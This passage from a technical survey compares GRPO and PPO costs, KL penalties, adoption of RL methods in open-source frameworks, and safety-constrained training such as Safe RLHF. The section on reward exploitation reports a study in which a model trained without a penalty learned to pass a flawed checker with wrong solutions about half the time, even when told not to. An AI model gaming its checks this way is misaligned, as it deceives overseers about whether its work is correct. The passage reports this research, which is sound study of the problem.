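and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. PPO's value model would have to predict that the policy solves this problem about a quarter of the time. GRPO estimates it from the group.

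GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a solution goes wrong only in its last line, the update also makes its good lines less probable. PPO's token-by-token value predictions can in principle be used to distinguish the good lines from the bad one.

Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects too. If two of the four solutions had been correct, each correct one would have had an advantage of 1 instead of 1.73. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for GRPO in TRL, warns that this scaling can bias training according to a question's difficulty, and TRL lets users turn it off. With a neural reward model, the scaling can also magnify noise. Scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72 produce the same advantages as scores of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so a difference too small for a person to notice can change the policy as much as a large one.

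### DeepSeek's reasons and GRPO's spread

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The abstract credits the method with improving mathematical reasoning and using less memory than PPO. GRPO's effect on reasoning is hard to judge from the model's score, because DeepSeek also attributes the score to a large new collection of mathematical web pages. The memory saving can be calculated, because GRPO removes the value model, which accounted for 112 of PPO's 252 GB in the earlier example with 7-billion-parameter models.

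DeepSeek used GRPO again for R1, and other developers soon built variants. Alibaba's Qwen team developed GSPO, which measures how far the policy has moved over a whole response instead of token by token. MiniMax introduced CISPO, which caps importance weights, with its M1 model. Besta and colleagues attribute the popularity of methods without a value model largely to lower memory use and simpler training at scale. This is an outside judgment, but it agrees with DeepSeek's stated reason. They also point to an exception, VAPO, a reasoning system that went back to a value model.

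Developers now often use GRPO to train the specialist models that they combine through on-policy distillation, as in DeepSeek V4. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this recipe with mathematics and code in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*. The recipe matched the accuracy of GRPO on both subjects together while using 42% less computation.

### What a group of rollouts costs

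Liu and colleagues count 10 arithmetic operations per parameter for every token that GRPO generates: 2 to generate it, 2 to recompute its probability and 6 to update the policy. A value model of the same size would add 2 for its prediction and 6 for its update, for a total of 18. GRPO therefore does about 56% as much arithmetic per token as it would with a value model.

GRPO needs several rollouts per prompt. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses 16 in its example settings for R1-style training. A batch of 1,024 rollouts then covers only 64 prompts, whereas PPO could use 1,024 different ones. This hardly matters if a team has plenty of computing power and few prompts. But if it wants to make one pass through a fixed set of prompts, GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt takes 160 operations per parameter for every token of response length, nearly nine times the 18 that PPO takes with one rollout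 per prompt.

Some of those rollouts are wasted, because every advantage in a group with identical rewards is zero. If the checker awards only 0 or 1 and the policy succeeds with probability p, a group of G independent rollouts has identical rewards with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Policy's success rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | Under 0.01% |
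| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

This affects safety training in particular. If a model already refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, a group of eight responses provides a learning signal only about 8% of the time, even though the remaining failures are what the developer wants to fix.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested remedies for this waste. They ran 1,668 training runs on six models of up to 4 billion parameters and fixed their hypotheses in advance. They gave each method the same token budget and also compared methods at equal training time. One common remedy, dynamic sampling, discards groups in which every response has the same score and generates replacements. On small Qwen3 models, its final accuracy was 1.8 points lower than plain GRPO's at equal tokens, because the discarded groups used up part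 of the budget.

Choosing prompts before generating anything worked better. Singh and colleagues predicted the policy's success rate on 24 candidate prompts and trained mostly on those with predicted rates closest to 50%. With the same number of tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another, but the other four showed no significant gain on the same pool of problems. The share of useful groups rose in every setting with the standard learning rate, so a larger share does not reliably produce a better model. Plain GRPO with twice the starting learning rate came within half a point of the gain.

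### The measured cost of a value model

The same study also put a kind of value model back into GRPO, using ridge regression, a simple linear method, to predict success from the policy's internal activations. Fitting it added 23% to 24% to training time. Singh and colleagues used the predictions in two ways and compared each with plain GRPO on 24 random seeds. At equal tokens, one version finished 0.7 points ahead of plain GRPO and the other 0.4 points behind, differences that could be due to chance. At equal training time, both finished behind, by 0.7 and 1.2 points.

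This supports leaving the value model out, at least for small models and short mathematical answers. But the figure of about a quarter doesn't apply to PPO's value model, which is a full language model. By the count above, a value model as large as the policy would add 80% to GRPO's arithmetic, though it might also predict better than a linear formula. Besta and colleagues argue that PPO's value model makes updates less noisy and assigns credit to individual tokens more accurately.

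### Step-by-step rewards at equal tokens and equal time

Another way to credit individual steps is to sample continuations from different points in a solution. Singh and colleagues cut each solution at five points and had the policy finish it several times from each cut. If two of four continuations from one cut reach the right answer, and all four do from the next, the steps between the two cuts get credit for raising the estimated chance of success from 50% to 100%.

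After the same number of updates, the step-by-step version with four continuations was 1.5 points more accurate than plain GRPO, but the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. With an equal token budget, plain GRPO made 584 updates and the step-by-step version made 50. In the first five seeds, the step-by-step version ended 14.3 points behind. The table gives the results from twelve new seeds.

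| Continuations per cut | Accuracy against plain GRPO, equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 1 | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

The gap is smaller when the methods are compared at equal time because the policy never trains on the continuations. The version with four continuations generated its whole token budget in 0.14 hours, while plain GRPO took 0.43 hours. It therefore generated about three times as many tokens per second, even though it learned much less.

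In a further test with longer answers, Singh and colleagues gave the step-by-step versions as much training time as plain GRPO, and none did better. The version with four continuations was 3.3 points behind, and the version with one was 1.1 points behind, a gap that could be due to chance. These results do not refute every step-by-step method. VinePPO, which also scores steps by sampling, outperformed GRPO in its developers' tests, which used nine continuations at every reasoning step and models already fine-tuned on the task. Singh and colleagues tested only an adaptation of VinePPO, which ended 1.1 points behind GRPO.

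### Removing the KL penalty too

With the value model gone and a checker supplying the rewards, the reference model is the only extra model left in the run. Setting the KL penalty's coefficient, β, to zero makes the reference model unnecessary. TRL now sets β to zero by default. The default was once 0.04, according to a forum answer, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* examined 13 reports on large open-weight models, 4 of which drop the penalty.

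Removing the reference model brings a modest saving. A pass by a reference model of the same size adds 2 operations to GRPO's 10, so removing it cuts the arithmetic by a sixth. In RLinf's 2025 timings of verl, this pass seemed to take only about 5% of a step. A frozen model also takes little memory. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*, a guide to another training library, still advertises a zero coefficient as "lower memory, faster".

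Hugging Face instead cites performance, saying that several studies had found that the penalty "is not essential for training with GRPO". Later tests support this. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the penalty, and its average accuracy on five tests was 53.37% with it and 53.97% without. With the paper's own reward, accuracy was higher with the penalty, by a similarly small margin.

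In *iGRPO* (2026), a paper on a GRPO variant for reasoning, a coefficient of 0.0001 scored highest, at 70.23%, but the other settings came close. The researchers chose zero "to reduce overhead and maintain efficiency". In this case they did choose based on efficiency, but only after the settings had performed almost equally well.

Those experiments measured reasoning and accuracy, not safety. They also provide little evidence about training with a reward model, where the policy may learn to produce text that scores well for bad reasons. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training that best practices for the penalty differ when rewards are checkable. TRL users who train on human preferences also get the default of zero that suits mathematics, unless they change it.

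### Whether the penalty prevents reward exploitation

The penalty can preserve safety training only if the reference model has had some. If training starts from a raw pretrained model, staying close to it preserves no refusals. Even with a safe reference, the penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out.

It can still stop a policy from exploiting its reward. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) isolates this effect in an experiment that trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems graded by a flawed checker. The policy could define its own test function, and the checker awarded full marks if that function ran without an error. The researchers counted a response as an exploit if it used this loophole and its solution was wrong.

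| Training | Correct solutions | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO without a penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with β at 0.05 | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with a penalty on behaviour under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

Without the penalty, the model exploited the checker about half the time, and slightly more often when instructed not to. The ordinary penalty eliminated the exploits but also most of the improvement in accuracy. The size of that loss is uncertain, because accuracy without the penalty varied by about six points between runs. The task also had an unusually easy loophole, so the result does not predict how often exploits would occur with a sound checker.

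Other evidence on exploitation is less informative about the penalty. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a related model trained by reinforcement learning, on tasks that require tools. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. The two models differ in their whole reinforcement learning stage, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

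### Harmful outputs and refusals

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, looked for harmful side effects of training on mathematics and code. Across five sets of harmful prompts, the share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning (mostly with GRPO) but rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. Results differed little between GRPO and REINFORCE++, a similar algorithm.

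The average is less reassuring than it looks because it includes starting models that had little safety to lose, including one that gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the largest prompt set. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was much safer to begin with, and its rate of harmful answers on that set of 1,000 prompts rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. That rise is too large to attribute easily to chance, although the other four sets showed little change. Two models that other groups had made from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by supervised fine-tuning reached 27.5% and 50.3%.

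Cho and colleagues kept a small penalty, with β at 0.0001 or 0.001, but their theory attributes little of the result to it. For any positive β, the theory predicts no change in safety when a response's chance of being correct is unrelated to its chance of being safe. None of these studies isolates the penalty's effect on harmful outputs after reasoning training. Researchers could isolate it by training the same safety-tuned model with β at zero and at several positive values, then reporting each version's drift from the reference model, harmful outputs, and refusals.

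When the reward favours safety, a strong penalty can weaken the safety training. *Safety Instincts* (2025) trained models to resist attacks by rewarding confident answers, and tested several values of β, the penalty's weight. With β at 0.0001, the model resisted 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on a reasoning test and 3.7 on a programming test. The researchers suspect that it had overlearned refusing. At 0.005 it resisted 98.3% and kept its abilities, and at 0.01 it resisted only 93.6%. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) used GRPO in verl for safety training with no penalty, setting β to zero.

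GRPO's way of comparing rollouts might offer some protection against learning harmful strategies. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) contrasts GRPO with an earlier experiment that used KTO, a method that learns from responses labelled good or bad. In each round, that experiment sampled 160 responses to different prompts and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so a rare harmful strategy could enter training if it scored well. GRPO compared only five responses to the same prompt, and the paper argues that a safety-trained model would seldom produce a harmful one among them.

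This argument has limits. If a harmful strategy appears in 1% of responses, a group of five has about a 5% chance of containing it, and a round of 160 has about an 80% chance. But each GRPO run generated 3,000 responses, so about 30 would contain the strategy at that rate. If one of those responses earned a reward of 1 and the other four in its group earned 0, it would get an advantage of 2, which would strongly push the model towards repeating the strategy.

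### Penalties that cover less

Some researchers restrict the penalty to the behaviour they want to preserve. The method in the last row of the loophole table penalises drift only in how the model responds without special instructions. It kept most of the accuracy gain but needs extra rollouts, which the ordinary penalty does not. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) applies the penalty only to harmless prompts, so the model can learn new refusals without starting to refuse ordinary requests.

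*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards solutions where small changes to the policy matter less, because the reward model tends to be more accurate there. In its tests, this worked better than a KL penalty with both human preferences and mathematical rewards.

The restricted penalty that needs the least compute may be the one in *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, which compares the policy with the reference model only on the prompt tokens. This penalty kept exploits below 3% on three tasks where standard training reached up to 100%, without reducing accuracy. The reference model still has to be available, but it doesn't have to process the responses, which in reasoning tasks are usually far longer than the prompts.

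## Which methods seven open-source frameworks took in

Meta and DeepSeek could write their own training software, but a team that relies on an open-source framework depends more on which methods it includes. In *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, released on October 20, 2026, Taiheng Pan of the University of Melbourne found that of 1,598 papers proposing a general reinforcement learning method for language models, only 37 (2.3%) had their method included in at least one of seven frameworks. The papers date from January 2025 to June 2026, when GRPO was already well known, so most of the evidence concerns refinements of methods like GRPO, not the choice between PPO, GRPO and DPO.

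### How Pan detected and dated inclusion

The seven frameworks are verl, TRL, OpenRLHF, NeMo RL, AReaL, slime and Alibaba's ROLL. Each lists its methods in predictable places, such as a registry of loss functions or a set of configuration fields. Pan wrote a program that read these places after every change to the main code and matched the option names to a catalogue of 65 methods. The matching is necessary because frameworks use different names for the same method. For example, clip-higher, which loosens PPO's limit on how far an update may raise a token's probability, is "clip_ratio_high" in verl and "epsilon_high" in TRL.

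This approach can miss a method with an unexpected name or location, so Pan also searched the frameworks' histories for citations of the papers. The search added nine papers to the 28 the program had found. An included method can be anything from a default setting to an example script, and only one of the 37 papers supplied an unconditional default.

The date of an inclusion is the day the code entered the main version. If a framework's developers released a lot of code at once, the method may be older, so Pan treats the date as an upper bound. Among recent methods with an exact date, the median delay after publication was 30 days. Alibaba's GSPO took three days. In the month GSPO was released, 43 other papers proposed a general method, and two were included.

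To count the methods that could have been included, Pan started with 139,135 computer science papers, kept the 6,939 that mentioned both language models and reinforcement learning, and classified these using their titles and abstracts. A method counted as general if it was the paper's main contribution and was not tied to one task. In a manual review of 200 papers, 188 matched their original classification.

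### Most methods were never proposed

Over five successive quarters, the number of new general methods in the literature rose from 72 to 386 per quarter, but the frameworks included only five to seven from each quarter within 180 days. The share included fell from 6.9% to 1.3%.

Maintainers rarely refused a method in public. Pan searched all 26,960 issues, code proposals and discussions in the seven projects. Of the 1,561 methods that no framework included, 1,500 had no thread citing the method's paper, and maintainers declined or redirected only 12. Of 28 proposals that had finished code but never got in, 14 drew no comments from anyone but the proposer. Maintainers may have considered other methods in chat groups or inside their companies, which leave no public record.

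Most of the selection therefore seems to happen before any review, when somebody decides whether a method is worth implementing. That person is often not the inventor. For 18 of the 37 included papers, a named contributor who was not an author of the paper contributed the code to at least one framework.

### What the included papers had in common

Pan compared 31 included papers from 2025 with 150 randomly chosen papers from the same quarters whose methods no framework had included.

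| Feature of the paper | Included | Not included |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a policy of 30 billion parameters or more | 41% | 10% |
| Changed a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in the existing loss | 29% | 9% |
| Added a training stage or model | 26% | 53% |
| Had an author from industry | 90% | 64% |
| Gave an observed training failure as its motivation | 84% | 70% |
| Released training code | 44% | 44% |
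| Reported the compute used | 19% | 29% |

These percentages come from few papers. The 29% represents nine papers, and the 41% represents 12 of the 29 papers that gave a model size. Pan also singled out model size and changes to the existing loss because they showed the largest ratios, which makes their statistical significance look stronger than it is. Still, both differences remained after Pan removed every paper from a company that maintains one of the frameworks. Large policies then appeared in 6 of 19 included papers and 9 of 119 others, and changes to the existing loss appeared in 6 of 21 included papers and 13 of 128 others.

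Confounding is a bigger problem, because a company that can train a 30-billion-parameter model can also run more thorough experiments, and its papers attract more attention. Maintainers may have responded to the evidence, to the company's name, or to a problem that appears only in large runs.

### Ease of fitting the existing code

If maintainers prefer methods that fit their code, small changes to the loss should get in more often. A rough calculation suggests that they do. There were 738 general methods from 2025 that no framework included. If Pan's sample is representative, about

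738 × 13 ÷ 149 ≈ 64

of them changed only a coefficient, clip, mask or weight. With the nine that got in, that makes 73 such methods, of which about 12% succeeded. For all other kinds of change, the figure is about 3%. But even among the methods that looked easiest to add, roughly seven in eight stayed out.

Maintainers' statements also support this explanation. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), a post on the library's first stable release, says that whether a method moves from TRL's experimental code to its stable core depends on how much people use it relative to the work of maintaining it. TRL's maintainers usually cited maintenance or weak demand when they declined a proposal.

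However, small changes to the loss did not need much less code. Pan found that merged proposals of this kind had a median of 88 lines, compared with 80 for new loss terms or sampling rules and 141 for new stages or models. Their advantage may be that users only have to set another coefficient, whereas a new model has to be loaded, placed on GPUs and kept in sync with the rest of the run.

### An observed training failure

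Of the 31 included papers, 26 (84%) named a training failure, compared with 70% of the others. This is weak evidence that solving a known problem helps a method get included, since a 70% rate would have meant about 22 papers instead of 26. The kind of problem mattered much more. Pan also counted the problems named in the abstracts of all 1,598 general methods.

| Problem named in the abstract | Methods | Included | Share |
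|---|---|---|---|
| Instability in mixture-of-experts models | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Extreme importance weights | 18 | 5 | 28% |
| Cost of the value model | 31 | 6 | 19% |
| Mismatch between generation and training software | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Noisy updates | 115 | 8 | 7% |
| Sparse rewards | 218 | 4 | 2% |
| Loss of diversity in responses | 156 | 2 | 1% |

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and most of the largest open models have this design. Inclusion rates were highest for methods that address problems arising mainly in large or long runs. Far more papers addressed sparse rewards and loss of diversity, but the frameworks included few of their methods.

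Users' complaints show a similar pattern. Of 7,075 issues and discussions opened since January 2025, 48 reported a training failure. Users blamed the mismatch between generation and training software in 12 of these, and never named sparse rewards or loss of diversity. Researchers may have been working on problems that framework users rarely noticed, although a user whose run collapsed might not have known the cause. Of the three explanations, this one accounts best for the large differences between types of method, but four successes out of six is far too few to estimate a rate.

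### Published efficiency

The frameworks took in six of the 31 methods that addressed the resources used by the value model (19%), about eight times the overall rate for general methods (2.3%). At the overall rate, the expected number would have been 0.7. Even if all 31 papers had come from the first quarter of 2025, when 6.9% of methods were taken in within 180 days, it would have been about two. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though with so few papers the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 36%.

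The higher rate may reflect ease of use rather than training efficiency, because removing a value model also removes a component that needs tuning and can fail. Adoption rates were even higher for methods that address two problems unrelated to efficiency.

The figures on compute reporting don't settle the question either. Included papers reported their compute less often than the others, but the difference is about three papers. A paper can also list its hardware without claiming an efficiency gain, or the reverse.

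Older methods provide a better test, because Pan recorded when their code first arrived in any of the seven frameworks.

| Method without a value model | Paper | First inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| ReMax | October 2023 | February 2025 |
| GRPO | February 2024 | January 2025 |
| RLOO, from *Back to Basics* | February 2024 | May 2024 |

Li and colleagues had reported that ReMax was faster than PPO, but it took almost 16 months to reach any of these frameworks, and only verl offers it today. GRPO's lower memory use had been public for 350 days when a framework first included the method, in the same month that DeepSeek released R1. At least one framework had included PPO since 2022, so a framework existed to which these methods could have been added. R1's success is a more plausible trigger for GRPO's inclusion than a memory saving known for nearly a year. RLOO's quick inclusion shows that a more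 efficient method did not always have to wait for a famous model.

REINFORCE++, another method without a value model, was in framework code 55 days before its paper appeared, so publication cannot have caused its inclusion. Jian Hu was the first author of both the REINFORCE++ paper and the OpenRLHF paper.

Efficiency had a clearer effect indirectly, when a change made for speed created the need for a new method. Frameworks became faster by generating text with separate software such as vLLM, which created the mismatch described earlier. Six of the seven frameworks now include truncated importance sampling, which caps the weights that correct for the mismatch, and six include a version that discards tokens whose weights are too extreme. TRL turns the capped version on by default, but only when the user generates text with vLLM.

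### Popular frameworks are not always fast

TRL came last in the published speed comparisons that included it, but in October 2026 it had almost twice as many GitHub stars as OpenRLHF. This suggests that speed does not decide which framework people use. The table combines counts from Pan with monthly downloads that Hugging Face published in March 2026. A dash means that the source's comparison did not cover the framework.

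| Framework | GitHub stars | Downloads per month | Large-model reports naming it | Recent methods included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 23,926 | 101,600 | 0 of 13 | 30 |
| TRL | 19,551 | 3.0 million | 0 of 13 | 24 |
| OpenRLHF | 10,097 | 3,600 | 0 of 13 | 9 |
| slime | 8,686 | – | 1 of 13 | 11 |
| AReaL | 5,843 | – | 2 of 13 | 14 |
| ROLL | 3,430 | – | 0 of 13 | 12 |
| NeMo RL | 2,074 | – | 1 of 13 | 14 |

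GitHub stars are a poor measure of use. People can star a project without installing it, and the star stays after they lose interest. In Hugging Face's comparison, LLaMA-Factory had 12 times as many stars as torchtune, another fine-tuning tool, but only a fourteenth of the downloads.

Downloads at least show that a computer fetched the software, but the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls the counts "highly inaccurate", partly because a computer that has stored a package doesn't download it again. PyPI Stats notes that automatic copying of the whole package repository adds to the counts, especially after a new release. A separate listing, ecosyste.ms' *trl*, gives 2.4 million downloads in one month, so the order of magnitude for TRL seems right.

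TRL has more than 800 times as many downloads as OpenRLHF, a gap too large for copying and storage alone to explain. But TRL also handles supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and other popular tools, including Unsloth and Axolotl, are built on it, so many of its downloads may have nothing to do with PPO or GRPO. Hugging Face also counts more than 130,000 public models trained with TRL. This count is better evidence of use because each model required a completed training run, but there is no matching count for verl or OpenRLHF.

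The ranking differs again in technical reports. Pan read 13 reports on open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters and found no mention of verl, TRL or OpenRLHF, the three frameworks with the most stars. Two reports mentioned AReaL, one slime and one NeMo RL, while most of the others described in-house systems. Technical reports are the best evidence of what developers of very large models use, but they contain little information about what everyone else uses.

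TRL's popularity suggests that many users care more about convenience than speed. Hugging Face says other systems are built for maximum throughput. It rates TRL as easy to set up, since TRL can run on a single GPU, and rates verl's infrastructure burden as very high. Hugging Face is comparing its own framework with rivals, but the trade-off makes sense because a team that trains a small model for an afternoon gains little from a framework that is twice as fast but takes two days to install.

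TRL's popularity also makes its choices matter more. Hugging Face writes that changing a default immediately affects the projects built on TRL, so those projects may now train without a KL penalty, as TRL does by default. A framework can therefore influence how people train models even if it is slow.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea poorly suited to that hardware and software can look like a failure and be abandoned. Hooker expected the problem to grow as chips became more specialised, since straying from the usual methods would then be harder.

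In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues (2023) measured part of the difficulty of leaving the usual combination of hardware and software. They tested just over 60 functions from each of three machine learning libraries on a GPU and on a TPU, Google's AI chip. On the TPU, 44% of the functions from PyTorch, the library on which most training frameworks are built, failed at least some of their tests, compared with 3% for JAX, whose developers designed it with TPUs in mind. Of the PyTorch functions that ran on both chips, 81% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. These results are from an old version of PyTorch, and they don't show that any good idea failed because of such problems.

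*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) denies that the winners are arbitrary. It argues that successful techniques apply general principles of intelligence in a form that GPUs can run efficiently, and that other hardware would lead to different techniques based on the same principles. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind consider a related objection in Computer Architecture Today. Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" holds that the methods that make best use of growing compute eventually win, which would mean that deep learning succeeded on merit. They reply that when everyone uses the same kind of hardware, the hardware lottery may only be harder to see, because people avoid alternatives that lack support, which keeps those alternatives unsupported.

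*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the hardware lottery "double-edged" because concentrating on what current tools do well can delay other ideas but also speed up progress.

The disagreement is about what would have happened if the losing ideas had received equal support, which Hooker admits is hard to test. Pan's data cannot settle this question because they don't measure whether the included methods were better. Li's test of 20 DPO variants suggests that the frameworks may have lost nothing by leaving out many of the other methods.

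The data show how such a lottery could work without anyone rejecting good ideas. TRL's maintainers look for visible demand before adding a method, but the most requested method across the seven frameworks drew only eight requests in 21 months. A method that is hard to run will have few users to ask for it. Researchers could test whether this excludes good methods by adding a random sample of the missing methods to one framework and comparing them with the included ones, using the same models, data and tuning budget.

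*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) extends Hooker's argument to benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks can also make one method look better than another, so the comparison would need safety tests as well as mathematics scores.

### No safety category in the tracker

Pan also published the data as a tracker that groups methods by the training failure they address. It uses 13 categories, including noisy updates, sparse rewards and the overhead of the value model. None covers harmful outputs, resistance to attack or compliance with a safety constraint. None of the 65 methods in the catalogue appears to have been designed for safety either. The closest may be GDPO, which three frameworks include. It normalises several rewards separately before combining them, so the other rewards are less likely to mask a safety score.

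The catalogue does not list Safe RLHF, although Sheng and colleagues ran it on the software that became verl. It does list ReMax, which they tested in the same paper. Code for Safe RLHF could still exist outside the places Pan searched.

These gaps do not show that frameworks reject safety methods. Pan's count of general methods leaves out papers about a single application, which would exclude much safety research. It also leaves out the whole DPO family, which would probably exclude DOOR and POET. The published totals are not enough to calculate an inclusion rate for safety methods. That would require identifying the safety papers among the 6,939 and tracing their code in the same way.

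A team also doesn't need a special algorithm for every kind of safety training. It can add a penalty for harmful answers to the reward and use ordinary GRPO. Safe RLHF sets a separate limit on harm, which requires at least one more model in the run. Extra models were half as common in papers whose methods the frameworks included as in the other papers.

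## What safety constraints and judges add to the cost of training

The training time added by a separate limit on harm depends on whether the limit needs another model, whether that model also learns during the run, and whether it writes out a judgment before returning a number. Safe RLHF (2023), which many later methods build on, adds a model that only returns a number.

### How Safe RLHF enforces a limit on harm

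Dai and colleagues trained two scoring models on crowdworkers' labels. The reward model learned to predict which of two responses was more helpful, and the cost model learned to predict which was more harmful. The cost model also learned to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. The crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, then ranked each pair separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A thorough answer to a dangerous question could therefore rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness.

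During training, the policy has to earn as much reward as possible while meeting a condition on its average cost:

average cost + d ≤ 0.

With d at 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower. In practice, training subtracts a penalty of λ × (average cost + d) from the reward. The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how much harm counts against helpfulness, and it changes during the run:

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α × λ_old × (average cost + d).

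It rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy is within it. In their third round, Dai and colleagues set d to 3 and α to 0.04, and started λ at 1. Suppose the recent average cost is −1, which is two points too high. Then

ln λ_new = 0 + 0.04 × 1 × (−1 + 3) = 0.08,

and λ becomes e^0.08 ≈ 1.083. If the average cost had been −5, λ would have fallen to 0.923.

The multiplier affects the policy through its advantages. Each token has one advantage for reward and another for cost, and the update uses

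(reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) ÷ (1 + λ).

If the two advantages are 1.0 and 0.8, the result is 0.10 when λ is 1 and 0.064 when λ is 1.083. When λ exceeds 1.25, the result is negative and the update makes the token less probable.

The limit applies to the average cost, not to the share of harmful responses. Nine responses with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +6 average exactly −3, so they meet the limit even though one in ten is harmful. The cost model also makes mistakes. In the third round, it correctly classified 85.88% of test responses as safe or unsafe.

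### The 2023 results and the methods that followed

Human evaluators rated the final model much more helpful than the starting one, so the drop in harmful responses described earlier did not come simply from refusing everything. But Dai and colleagues built the evaluation set themselves, partly from their own attack prompts, and they started from Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model with little safety training. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much the method would improve a current model.

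Dai and colleagues also replaced the changing multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and moderate weights still did worse than Safe RLHF when GPT-4 judged the responses. Finding a good fixed weight by trial and error takes several training runs, so a changing multiplier could save more computation than the cost model uses. It doesn't remove all the tuning, because they still changed d, α and the starting value of λ between rounds.

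Later work has tried to fix several weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses instability in training. The multiplier and the policy can keep shifting in response to each other, so the safety of the final model may depend on when training stops. The paper changes both updates so that the last version of the policy, which is the one a developer releases, provably converges. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier rule to models that also process images.

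Other successors avoid parts of the training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which pursues Safe RLHF's goal with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. The paper's own method leaves the model's parameters frozen and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. This moves some of the computation from training to use, where it recurs with every response.

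### Safety limits inside GRPO

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, found that simply adding a multiplier to GRPO does not work as a way to train with a safety limit. GRPO seems to need little compute for this because it has no value model. Han trained a 2-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, and set limits of 10% for harmful help on harmful requests and 10% for refusals of harmless ones.

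The first problem arises because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. For a harmful request, Han's reward is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the response is harmful. The penalty subtracts λp, leaving 1 − (1 + λ)p. Suppose four responses have harm probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5.

| λ | Rewards | Advantage of the most harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | −1.73 |
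| 3 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, −1.0 | −1.73 |

The larger multiplier spreads the rewards out, and dividing by that spread cancels the change. In Han's runs with this setup, the multiplier on harm climbed above 3, but the harmful-output rate on new prompts was 10.2%, compared with 8.9% for GRPO with no limits. Standardising the reward and the penalty separately, as GDPO does with several rewards, solves the problem. A team using GDPO would still have to add the multiplier's update rule.

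The second problem is that a model can rank responses well and still misjudge how often something happens. Han used a frozen 4-billion-parameter language model as the scorer. On harmless requests, its average estimate of the refusal probability was 0.18, when the true rate was about 0.02. Training therefore penalised refusals that rarely happened, which weakened the pressure to refuse harmful requests. With separate standardisation but the uncorrected scorer, the harmful-output rate was 7.6%. After Han used labelled examples to correct the scorer's probabilities, the rate fell to 4.8%, averaged over three runs.

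Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on a test of 100 prompts, but stayed at or below 2% on a larger set of 400. The same language model judged the final responses and labelled the examples for the correction, which could have made the result look better than it was. Han checked this in a related setup by using another model's labels, and the harmful-output rate was 6.6% instead of 6.1%.

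These limits required no extra model, because the scorer's answers already supplied the reward. But Han took the labelled examples from an earlier run without limits. A team starting from scratch would also need to do that run, unless it had already done one for comparison.

### What a cost model adds to each step

Sheng and colleagues tested both PPO and Safe RLHF, but the speedups they quote compare frameworks, not methods. With 7-billion-parameter models on 128 GPUs, HybridFlow was 1.71 times as fast as OpenRLHF for Safe RLHF and 1.68 times as fast for PPO. Switching from OpenRLHF to HybridFlow therefore reduced Safe RLHF's training time relative to PPO's by only about 2% (1.71 ÷ 1.68 ≈ 1.02).

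Comparing the methods' throughput in the paper's plots would probably overstate how much the safety limit slows training, because the tested version of Safe RLHF, unlike the PPO version, also trains the policy on ordinary text.

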